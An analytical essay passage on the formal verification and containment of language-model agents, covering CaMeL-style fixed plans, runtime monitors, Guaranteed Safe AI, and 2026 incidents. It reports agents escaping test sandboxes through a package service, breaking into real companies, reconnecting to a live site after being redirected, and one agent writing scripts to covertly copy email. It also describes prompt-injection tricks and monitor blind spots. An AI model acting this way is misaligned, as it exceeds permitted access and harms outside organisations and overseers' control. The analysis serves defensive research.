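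The planner had to anticipate what might appear on a screen it could not see, such as a request to accept cookies or a browser that was already open. Plans averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for the email and banking tasks that CaMeL's developers had used, but 41 tool calls and 40 branches for the computer tasks. About half of the steps in the computer-task plans were fallbacks that a given run never used. Attackers could not add steps, but they could get the agent to click on an advertisement by disguising it as a cookie notice. Two safeguards, comparing the screen image with the page's underlying code and asking a second model, gave only probabilistic protection.

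### Rules about whole runs

Other researchers keep the ordinary agent, which chooses each action after seeing the last result, and check those actions against written rules as it runs. A typical rule has a trigger, such as a call to the payment tool, and a test that the call must pass. Bensalem and colleagues summarize several such systems. AgentSpec is a small language for writing these rules, and it prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of tests with agents that write code. VeriGuard generates a policy in advance, proves properties of it, and enforces it with a light monitor. It reduced the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. Agent-C covers rules about the order of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. It turns them into logical constraints that a solver enforces while the model produces its output, and its agents followed every such rule on retail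 and airline tasks.

These guarantees apply to the rules as written. If the invoice agent's rule is "never pay the same invoice number twice", a monitor that remembers past payments can enforce it perfectly, but a supplier who sends the same bill under two numbers will still be paid twice. These monitors also do not check a plan against the current state of the world, so they have the limit that Bensalem and colleagues see in any single layer.

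A monitor that can only block actions also cannot enforce every kind of rule. "Every approved invoice gets paid" is a liveness property, meaning that something must eventually happen. No single action breaks it, because the payment might still come later. CaMeL's fixed plans make such rules checkable, since the whole program exists before the agent does anything, and this is the main idea of CaMeLoT. It works in four steps:

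1. It turns the planning model's program into a finite set of states, one for each point in the program, with the possible moves between them.
2. It labels each state with the tools that the program has called so far and with the inputs that are tainted, meaning that they derive from an untrusted source.
3. A model checker, nuXmv, searches every path for a violation of each rule.
4. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes the offending path in words and asks the planning model to repair the program.

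The rules are in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The payment rule from the previous example is

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state on every path". The formula requires that whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted. A liveness rule uses AF, which means "eventually, on every path".

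The people who model-checked the Remote Agent had to simplify its code by hand. CaMeLoT can build its model automatically because CaMeL's planner writes in a restricted language without open-ended loops. Where the program repeats a step for each item in a list, CaMeLoT assumes that the repetition may stop after any number of rounds. It therefore rejects some harmless programs, but does not miss violations that depend on the number of repetitions. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper makes the same trade-off, since it may refuse any program it cannot clear.

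Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of 28 existing CaMeL policies in this form. The other six depend on facts that are unknown until the program runs, such as who has access to a shared file at that moment, so CaMeL still has to check those policies during the run. In another test, they wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, and one unsafe plan to break each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL that only tracked tainted data caught one. Because the researchers wrote the plans to break the rules, the test shows what the notation can express but doesn't measure how often real unsafe plans would slip through.

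One of the seven rules also shows how a formula can fail to express what people intended, even when the model checker works correctly. The rule is described as "Human approval before strong action", where a strong action might be cutting a computer off from the network. The formula requires only that the program has already called the tool that *requests* approval. The plan that Nikolaou and colleagues treat as safe calls this tool and, on the next line, disconnects the computer without checking the answer. Unless the tool itself halts the program after a refusal, the plan would pass the check and disconnect the computer even if the approver said no.

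### Guaranteed Safe AI

The gate, the fixed plan and the rules all constrain the requests that an agent sends. They give no direct assurance about what happens in the world afterwards. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach in 2024, under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. Seshia, whose 2016 paper explained why the ingredients of verification are so hard to write down for learned systems, was one of the co-authors. The proposal has three components:

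- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, in a form that other people can check.

In the notation K, S ⊢ R, the world model corresponds to K and the safety specification to R. The AI system, or a simpler controller that it designs, has to supply S. Dalrymple and colleagues treat each component as a matter of degree. A world model may be crude or detailed, and the proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

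For the invoice agent, such a specification might be that in any month the company has at most a 0.1% chance of paying for goods it never received. Proving this would require a model of deliveries, staff mistakes and the ways people defraud companies, with a probability for each, whereas the gate's proof needed three assumptions about a tool, a bank and a register.

Andrew Dickson objected later in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, while the danger is in the physical world. Any description of a physical system is an approximation, and nobody can measure the starting conditions completely enough to prove much about how the system will behave over long periods. The gravest threats, such as an engineered disease, involve living bodies and whole societies, which are among the hardest systems to model. He also argued that a proof cannot accompany a physical device the way it can accompany a program,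 because the buyer would have to inspect the device to see whether it still matches the description.

Supporters of the proposal, including its co-author Nora Ammann, replied that its guarantee is relative to the world model and was never a promise of certainty about the world. They said the model can represent uncertainty explicitly and err on the side of caution. They also expect to start in narrow fields where engineers already have good models. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The plan announced in 2024 was for AI systems to help people write world models and proofs for particular industrial systems, and for a verified "gatekeeper" to stand between an AI controller and the machinery.

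Dickson's objection holds for spacecraft too. K was false for Schiaparelli and for ispace's first lander, yet engineers learned to rely on spacecraft because the laws of motion and the behaviour of a power supply are well understood, and because most craft had a safe mode for everything else. The reply is therefore convincing for an electricity grid, which resembles a spacecraft in both respects. It helps much less with an agent that answers email, because the world model would have to predict people.

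### What the protection costs

Most of these defences make agents less useful, and several groups have measured by how much. A common test is AgentDojo, a collection of 97 ordinary tasks with simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools, together with attacks that researchers can plant in the data.

| Defence | Test | Effect on tasks solved, with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, tested by Debenedetti and colleagues | AgentDojo | 77%, against 84% without it |
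| CaMeL in each of several agents, tested by Peters-Gill and colleagues | 112 industrial maintenance tasks, five models | 21.6 percentage points lower on average, 13.4 points lower for the two strongest models |
| SecureClaw, tested by Ma and Schmid | AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 60.8%, against 70.1% without it |
| Fixed plans for screen-operating agents, tested by Foerster and colleagues | OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks | Up to 57% of the performance of leading models |

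The figures are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differ, and in each case the system's builders ran the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues and Foerster and colleagues also ran their agents without any security policies. A company that switched policies on would probably lose more. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on AgentDojo using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. CaMeL and CaMeLoT both refused 17 tasks although none of the data contained an attack, and both failed on another 22 because the plan did not do what the user had asked.

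Most of the loss in the multi-agent tests came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes a result shows that a task needs an extra step. An ordinary agent adds the step, but a CaMeL agent can take it only if the planning model planned for it. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe another failure in which an assistant agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as normal. They also had to specify the format of each tool's output in advance, because the planner has to handle the output without seeing it.

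Protection tended to reduce performance less for stronger models, which plan better. It can even improve performance when an agent is under attack. On AgentDojo with attacks planted in the data, SecureClaw's agent solved 56.6% of the tasks, compared with 47.2% for the unprotected agent, and the share of successful attacks fell from 31.5% to 0.6%.

Stronger models also make the protection look less necessary. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent benchmark without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as immunity, because in a large public competition, people who adapted their attacks to the model found some that worked against every leading model. Resistance to a fixed set of attacks is also a different kind of evidence from CaMeL's guarantee, which does not depend on how clever the attack is.

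### Monitors and the verifier tax

The evidence on monitors that check one action at a time is weaker. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. It describes runtime monitoring as the most mature way of enforcing safety, and cites a study in which monitoring cut household agents' unsafe actions by 65.37%, so about a third still happened. That reduction may be useful in a household, but it is a much weaker result than the gate's limit of £5,000 a day. The review adds that the guarantees of such monitors cover only single steps or short sequences.

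Its most striking figure comes from a study of customer service agents, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax and attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes, but the study itself supports a different explanation.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, used a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers and must follow written rules, such as checking the customer's identity first. They ran two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, through 2,970 conversations. In one set-up the model acted directly. In the other two, the same model also served as a planner and a verifier, which could reject a proposed action and ask for another. Only one of these two gave the verifier the rules in its instructions.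 After three rejections in a row the last proposal went ahead anyway, which happened in only 28 conversations.

Agents rarely completed tasks safely and correctly, whether or not they had a verifier. The rate was between 0% and 5.3% with a verifier and between 0% and 2.6% without one, and the verifier did not lower it in any of the four pairings of model and business. The overall share of completed tasks, safe or not, changed by at most 3.4 percentage points in either direction. The low rate of safe completion therefore reflects agents that almost never finished a task within the rules even without supervision, rather than an effect of the verifier. Agents did process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text when they had to plan, propose and verify, and Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" to mean this added computing.

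The 94% figure also needs care. It comes from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in the shop. There, the agent completed 21.2% of tasks by breaking a rule when it had no verifier and 20.9% when it had the verifier with the rules, which is hard to reconcile with a verifier that stopped nearly all violations. This is probably because the verifier and the researchers' audit were counting different things. Over 93% of this model's violations in the shop involved invented identifiers. In one case a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. Sah and colleagues say that a verifier working from text alone struggles to notice that nobody supplied such a detail.

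They propose that a conventional program should check whether every identifier appeared in an earlier result. CaMeL's labels record much the same information. Their own verifier was a language model with the same weaknesses as the agent it supervised, so the study is poor evidence against putting a small, conventional program in charge. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested conventional checks. Its gates are short Python tests that check a tool's inputs and the database before each action. They made agents safer and also increased the number of tasks the agents completed. The benchmark's tools would carry out actions that broke the rules, and such an action could silently damage the records so that the agent could no longer finish the task. When a gate blocked the action, the agent could still recover. The invoice agent's gate would help in the same way if it stopped a payment of the wrong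 amount, because the agent could then try again, whereas a completed payment may be hard to reverse.

The agents in Sah and colleagues' tests were weakest at recovering from a refusal, and in nearly 85% of cases they failed to find an acceptable alternative after an intervention. Sah and colleagues tested models of 9 and 20 billion parameters, and acknowledge that much larger ones may recover better. SecureClaw returns a fixed hint with each refusal to help the agent recover, for example that it could save a draft and ask for approval.

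Dantas and colleagues graded the certainty of their nine main claims on a scale that medical reviewers use. They gave seven the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each claim rests on one or two studies in a narrow field, and the verifier tax rests on one. Of the 38 studies, they judged 6 to have a low risk of bias, 14 a moderate risk and 12 a high risk, and the other 6 made no empirical claim. They found no approach that was at once sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the meaning of the original requirement, with little loss of usefulness.

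## Whether an agent's environment can be bounded

The gate in front of the company's bank account can be relied on only if its three assumptions about the payment tool, the bank and the register of suppliers are true. A fraudster has a reason to make one of them false, whereas Perseverance faces no such adversary on Mars. This difference is the first point on which views about language-model agents divide.

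### Errors that data can correct

Engineers often start with a wrong physical model and improve it by measuring. Suppose a planner's model allows 90 minutes to warm a camera, but the first 25 warm-ups take 50 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The uncertainty in that average is 5/√25, or 1 minute, and after 100 warm-ups it is half a minute. The engineers can cut the allowance to 65 minutes and still have a margin of three standard deviations. The camera's warm-up time does not depend on the allowance, so the old measurements stay valid under the new design. EO-1's team corrected its estimate of the command delay in this way, and Perseverance's team tested its planner against temperatures the rover had already recorded.

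Data help less where conditions are new. Each landing happens only once, so ispace had no earlier descents over the cliff on its lander's path to learn from. Hardware also changes as it ages. But cliffs and worn switches don't depend on what the engineers decided to check.

An adversary chooses attacks in response to the agent and its defences. Suppose the invoice agent has read 10,000 emails without paying a false invoice. If future emails came from the same mixture as past ones, its failure rate would be below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. But a fraudster who finds a wording that works will reuse it, and the next hundred emails may all contain it. Once the gate refuses any account outside the register, the fraudster's obvious next step is to steal an employee's login and change the register. The proof about the gate would still be valid, but the assumption K would be false, partly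 because the gate had blocked the simpler attack.

Defenders can collect past attacks and block them, but attackers can still use any attack outside that collection.

Software environments also change faster than physical ones, even without an attacker. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its own systems change rapidly, and that security gaps often open when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. It concluded from a recent accident that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough.

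### Four failures of containment

To learn which safeguards a model needs before release, AI developers test how well it can break into computer systems. The model typically has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target inside a closed test environment, or sandbox. Developers switch off the filters that would normally block such work so they can measure the model's full ability. Safety then depends on the sandbox, and "the agent cannot reach anything real" becomes part of K.

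In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each learned that an assumption of this kind had been false. OpenAI published a technical report, and the evaluation organisation METR published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its case in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Google confirmed a similar case to reporters, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). AISI, which tests other companies' models, gave its account in *Incident Report*.

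| Tests | False assumption | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents without a direct internet connection could not reach outside systems or one another | Hugging Face, whose systems the agents had entered, disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later |
| Anthropic, from April | The test machines had no internet connection | Anthropic, when it searched old test records in July |
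| Google, in May | The test machines had no internet connection | Irregular, the company running the tests, which told Google in late July |
| AISI, July | Agents with internet access would not direct it at real people | AISI's security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began |

### An indirect route out

OpenAI's agents needed software packages, which normally come from the public internet. To avoid connecting the agents to the internet, OpenAI ran an internal service that fetched packages for them. The network can be drawn as a diagram in which an arrow from one machine or service to another means the first can send requests to the second. OpenAI had removed the arrow from the agents' machines to the internet, but arrows still led from those machines to the package service and from the package service to the internet. A previously unknown flaw in the service let agents send their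 own requests along that path.

Many test runs shared the service, so it also connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The counts are approximate because METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

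There were warnings before the boundary failed. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy use took the service down, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

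An alert on 19 July about separate activity inside OpenAI's systems started the investigation that led to Hugging Face. The two companies realised they might be looking at one incident only when they compared findings. Engineers usually learn within hours that a lander has crashed, but OpenAI's boundary had been open for twelve days before anyone there connected the activity in its systems to the incident at Hugging Face.

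The boundary also depended on the assumption that each task had a solution inside the sandbox. Of the 898 tasks in the test set, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own evaluations. These 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A spacecraft planner reports failure when it cannot find a plan, but these agents kept looking, and they could look beyond what the test's designers had described.

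The gap also affected the model that drove most of the attack. OpenAI did part of that model's training during the weeks when the package service was already open to misuse. Some training tasks rewarded agents that used unintended parts of their surroundings, which made the behaviour more likely, and a later review found that such probing had increased during one of the training runs. An error in a spacecraft's K may let a stuck switch defeat the planner, but it doesn't make the planner better at finding stuck switches.

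### A boundary that existed only in the instructions

Anthropic's and Google's models had no barrier to overcome, because in both cases a connection that should have been closed was open. Both companies had used Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests the security of AI systems. Anthropic had told its model that it was in a simulation without internet access, and when the model reached real companies' systems, it treated them as part of the exercise. In one of Anthropic's tests and one of Google's, the fictional target shared its name with a real company.

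Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic found six runs, across three incidents, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, or about one run in 23,500. If the runs were independent, a team that read the records of a thousand of them would have had a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An engineer could have found the open connection at any time by trying to load a web page from the test machine. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet route before the tests would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

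As with Mars Polar Lander, the gap was between two groups. A person familiar with the tests told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that this left room for different expectations about internet access. Irregular says it has since fixed all the problems it knows of.

Outsiders did not provide a safeguard. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Google told the three companies its model had entered, but according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), it saw no need to tell the public because the companies had suffered no damage. The public learned of the case from the *Wall Street Journal* in September.

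Google says that its model stopped each time it recognised a real company. Of Anthropic's three models, one carried on after recognising that its target was real, one convinced itself again that everything was simulated, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases. In any case, a boundary that works only if the model notices it relies on an assumption about the model, so it gives no assurance that the environment itself is bounded.

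### Access left open on purpose

AISI had no such misunderstanding. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access, both so that they could download tools and because a human attacker would have it. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on the vigilance of people outside the institute.

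AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. K became false even though the environment had not changed, because K was an assumption about what an agent would do with the internet, and newer agents could do more with it. Spacecraft engineers seldom face this problem because each new planner gets its own test campaign, while a new language model can go into an existing test environment in an afternoon.

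No agent escaped the sandbox that separated the agents from AISI's other systems. AISI also reports that none tried to, so the result is weak evidence of the sandbox's strength.

### Cases from the autumn

Changes to test procedures in August and September did not end the incidents. In October the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents a deliberately impossible task and told them never to stop. They had to obtain official answers to non-existent problems in a mathematics benchmark owned by the research organisation Epoch AI. The available account is second-hand. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post, retells a 16 November report by the security news site BleepingComputer. According to the post, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website on 20 October, and Epoch AI noticed. When the researchers moved the experiment to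 a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and reconnected to the real site. The researchers blocked that route, and agents looked for others. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a different kind of case, reported in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. An agent whose working context had been reset wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. This is a problem for the company with the invoice agent, because its model of the environment assumes that every adversary is external.

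### Whether the boundary can be verified

These failures look repairable to anyone who sees a software boundary as something engineers build. A network's operator decides which connections to allow, so a list of them can be complete, as an airline's timetable can. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, an employee of the security company Forescout argues that the instructions described one boundary while the technology enforced another, a problem security teams have dealt with for decades.

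A program can search the diagram for any path of arrows from the agents to the internet, however long, and this takes little computing even for a large network. Checking only for direct arrows was not enough. To allow for unknown flaws, engineers can assume that an agent may take over any service it can reach, and add every arrow that a hijacked service could use. If no path to the internet remains, the agents are contained whatever flaws the services have. Such a worst-case model is no use for cars in traffic, but it works here because engineers can change the network to remove arrows. OpenAI removed the package service from its test environment, and says its new architecture allows for the possibility that any single service or machine is compromised.

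K is then much shorter. It consists of the claims that the diagram shows every connection and that the firewalls and the isolation between virtual machines work. As with the proof about the relay, engineers do not have to foresee the cause of a failure.

The opposing view is that a capable agent will keep finding what the diagram omits. The strongest evidence is that OpenAI closed the routes it had discovered on 5 and 6 July, but within about a day of resuming the tests its agents got out again through a separate, previously unknown flaw. The number of attempts also matters. If a single run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding some omission, 20,000 independent runs have an 86% chance of finding at least one, and METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Once agents can exchange messages, they can all use what one of them discovers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist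 at Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could easily spread from computer networks to financial markets.

OpenAI concedes part of this in its remedies. It intends to have its own models continuously attack its test environments to check that the guarantees still hold. This is sensible, but unlike up-front assurance, it relies on finding each new gap before another agent does.

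The July repair is still poor evidence that verification cannot work, because OpenAI had patched known routes in a service that was still connected to the internet and had done no such verification. The Anthropic and Google cases do not show agents defeating a boundary either, since the boundary was missing. The engineering view therefore seems better for agents that can work inside a sealed environment, such as a programmer's agent that needs a fixed set of packages. For these agents, the obstacles are the cost of sealing the environment and the care it requires.

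The case for bounding the environment is much weaker for an agent whose job is to deal with outsiders. Engineers can limit what the invoice agent sends to the bank, as the gate does, but anyone with an email address can write to it, and they can't remove that channel. AISI's exercise had the same difficulty, and the remedy there is to make testers justify internet access each time and to give them finer control over it, which narrows the environment without closing it.

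### What a record of containment would have to contain

A long period without incidents would not settle the question alone, because a sandbox that no agent has tried to leave would also have no incidents. The number of attempts is more informative. If agents had tried to leave a sandbox 5,000 times and never succeeded, the chance of success per attempt would probably be below 0.06%, but only for those agents. The best evidence for the engineering view would be for operators to publish their permitted connections, count attempts, and then get the same result with a stronger model in the same unaltered sandbox. It would also help if any faults were departures from the written design and the operator's checks caught them before an agent did.

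The other reading would gain support if each repair were followed by a kind of escape that the previous review had not considered, and if the time between escapes did not lengthen as engineers learned. What happened at OpenAI over the summer fits that pattern, but it consists of one hurried repair and one further escape. Anthropic's review is the only one of the four with a large denominator, but its 141,006 runs took place in environments that were open, so we can't tell from them how often a closed environment would have contained the models.

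## Whether tasks can be written as checkable requirements

An agent can do the wrong thing even in a perfectly sealed environment. To rule this out in advance, someone has to state the right behavior precisely enough for a program to check. This statement is the requirement R in K, S ⊢ R. The second point of disagreement is whether the everyday tasks people give agents can have such a requirement.

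One of EO-1's safety rules was that an "off" command must follow each "on" command to an instrument within a time limit. A program can check a test run against this rule using only the command log and the limit, and anyone who runs it on the same log will get the same answer. A request to a language-model agent such as "Tidy up my inbox" comes with no such check. Two people may disagree about whether the agent tidied the inbox well, and the owner may change their mind a week later after finding a message missing.

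### What an oracle for a tidy inbox would need

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context do not determine a single intended sequence of actions. "Tidy up my inbox" leaves at least these questions open:

- Does "inbox" include subfolders, or a mailbox that the owner shares with colleagues?
- Which messages are clutter? Newsletters probably are, but what about old receipts, or everything the owner has already read?
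- Should the agent archive the clutter, label it, move it to the trash or delete it for good? May it also unsubscribe from mailing lists?
- Which messages must stay whatever happens, such as unpaid invoices?
- Is one leftover newsletter a failure?
- What should the agent do with messages that arrive while it is working?
- Does the owner want to see a list before anything moves?

The owner could answer all of them. Suppose they settle on this rule: move to the trash every message in the main folder that came from a mailing list, is more than 90 days old and has never been open, unless the sender is in the address book, and change nothing else. Let B be the set of messages in the folder at the start, C the messages in B that meet the conditions, and N the messages that arrive during the work. The oracle then checks that the folder's final contents, A, satisfy

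A = (B \ C) ∪ N

where \ means "without" and ∪ means "together with". It also checks that the trash has gained exactly the messages in C. This is as precise as EO-1's rule, and the Remote Agent's oracle judged plans by logical statements of a similar kind.

The rule is probably still wrong. A school may send its calendar for the year through a mailing list, and the rule would move an unread copy to the trash after 90 days. The agent would pass verification even if the owner then missed parents' evening. The owner could add an exception for the school, but may not think of it until the calendar is gone. Flight engineers also wrote requirements that turned out wrong, but they had reviewers, years of preparation and a spacecraft with one agreed purpose, while the owner of the inbox typed four words. For a one-off job, writing the rule may take longer than tidying the inbox by hand.

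### What agents do with the gaps

Researchers can write oracles for test tasks because they decide what their imaginary user meant. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 69 kinds of maintenance job on software systems, such as deleting stale branches (abandoned lines of work in a shared code repository). Its scheme follows an access-control model from the US standards agency NIST, in which a request has to specify an action, an object and an environment. For each job, the researchers listed what the agent should change and what it must leave alone, and a program compared the system before and after with both lists. They worded each job in 32 ways, from a complete instruction to one that mentioned only "the old one" when several things were old.

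The test covered five combinations of model and surrounding program. Agents changed the wrong thing, or more than they needed to, in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. When agents acted, 67.9% of runs were correct and stayed within bounds if the instruction named its target in full, compared with 8.6% if it was vaguest about the target. Agents were about as likely to act when a mistake would spread through a shared live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

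Most of the models were small, and the oracle accepts only one answer. If an instruction fits four branches equally well, an agent or a person who picks one will usually fail. A more useful measure is how often agents asked which branch the user meant, which ranged from 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. The rate depended on the surrounding program as well as the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under one program and 10.5% under another. Ji and colleagues also concede that the smallest permissible change is debatable for a few tasks, so even specialists who had chosen the user's intention themselves could not always state it beyond dispute.

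*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that includes stronger models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol. It has seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and in each of the others the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Each of five models ran every version three times under each of four surrounding programs, for a total of 20,160 runs. The oracle always judged a run by the complete version of the task.

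| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents mostly failed to finish when the goal was missing, which a user would notice. When the constraints were missing, they finished as many tasks as before but broke a constraint in every finished run, though a user who looked only at the result would see a completed task.

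Because agents in the bottom row had not received the rules, the row shows only that they did not work out for themselves which tools to leave alone. Huang and colleagues had deliberately supplied tools that reached protected information or went beyond the task's limits. Answering agents' questions would have helped little, because they seldom asked about constraints. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that did ask had received the complete instructions, compliance in the two constraint versions would have risen by less than five percentage points.

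### Translating words into formal statements

Users might not have to write formal statements themselves, because a language model could translate their ordinary words and leave the planning and checking to conventional software. But on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language kept the meaning of the original. This is the main evidence Dantas and colleagues give for calling specification the bottleneck in making agents safe.

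*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark two years older than the review, tested language models on translation into PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems to a computer. A PDDL description consists of a domain file, which defines the possible actions, and a problem file, which gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. The models received the domain file and a description in English, and had to write the problem file. All the problems came from three toy worlds, in which a robot stacks blocks, carries balls between rooms or paints floor tiles.

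Checking the answers was difficult because many different files can describe the same problem. A goal does not have to list every fact that will be true at the end, so one file may include a fact that another leaves out. The checking program handles this in three steps:

1. It turns the model's file and the correct file into graphs, with the objects and the facts about them as points and lines between them.
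2. It adds to the goal in each graph all the facts that must be true in every state that meets the goal and that the robot can reach from the start.
3. It looks for a way to pair up the objects so that the two graphs match.

GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, wrote valid PDDL files 96.1% of the time. A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems it wrote, but only 24.8% matched the problem described in the English text. For example, if the text asks a robot to bring two balls to one room and the model's file mentions only one, the planner finds a plan and a validator confirms that it meets the goal in the file, but the other ball stays where it was. Every check after the translation succeeds because all of the checks use the wrong requirement R.

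The upper figure, 34.2%, is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, after extra training on examples, so the range spans two models, both from 2024. Two of the three domain files do not sort objects into types, but the models kept adding types, apparently because they had learned from versions of the same puzzles that do. This mistake caused a significant share of the errors. Scores rose considerably when the checker ignored it, so the low figures partly reflect errors in notation.

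Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, repeated the exercise with newer models. They allowed each model up to two repairs, guided by error messages and a language-model critic. The ranges below cover runs with and without a worked example in the instructions.

| Model | Planetarium problems, same meaning | Problems with time and quantities, exact match |
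|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27–42% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93–98% | 7–13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 22–25% |

On the toy worlds, models from 2026 have nearly closed the gap that the review describes. Each run had about 60 problems, so a model with a perfect score could still have a true error rate of up to about 5%.

The right-hand column is harder to interpret. It counts a file as correct only if it matches the reference file apart from names and order, but a file that fails this test may still mean the same thing. No program can yet compare meanings for these problems, so nobody knows how many of the translations are wrong. The critic's judgments were too unreliable to settle this. When Rosa and colleagues judged 24 translations by hand, the critic agreed with them on 13, which is about as good as tossing a coin. It had rejected 8 of the 17 they considered faithful and accepted 3 of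 the 7 they did not.

The English in these tests was also close to the correct files. Much of it lists facts one by one, such as which block is on which, and for one benchmark a program generated it from the correct file. High scores show that a model can transcribe a task that somebody has already stated in full. The words "tidy up my inbox" do not answer the questions about the inbox, so even an accurate translator cannot find the answers there. A model could propose answers and ask the owner to confirm them. Rosa and colleagues suggest this as future work but did not test it.

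### Choosing what to prove

Code has definite behaviour and often comes with documentation, so "correct" should be easier to define for code than for most things. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pre-QED* that even for code, the main difficulty has moved from how to prove a statement to which statement to prove.

They were responding to OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem. It builds on fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz a library, a collection of functions that other programs call, a tester needs a short program that calls those functions, known as a fuzz harness. OSS-Verify has a language-model agent prove that harnesses developers have already written never crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. A separate proof checker verifies the result, so nobody has to trust the agent. The project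 covered 239 harnesses from 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. By comparison, verifying a single small operating-system kernel, seL4, took specialists about 20 person-years.

A proof of this kind covers only what the harness does. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. Its harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it again, and the proof that this never crashes is correct. But the reading function has a bug. It compares the length of a request with the length of the whole stream, when it should use the part that remains:

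1. The stream holds 64 bytes. A program asks for 40 and receives the first 40.
2. The program asks for 40 more. Only 24 remain, but 40 is less than 64, so the function accepts the request.
3. The function copies 40 bytes, and the last 16 come from memory beyond the end of the stream.

Reading in chunks is the normal way to use such a function, so ordinary programs would trigger the bug even though the library had a correct proof.

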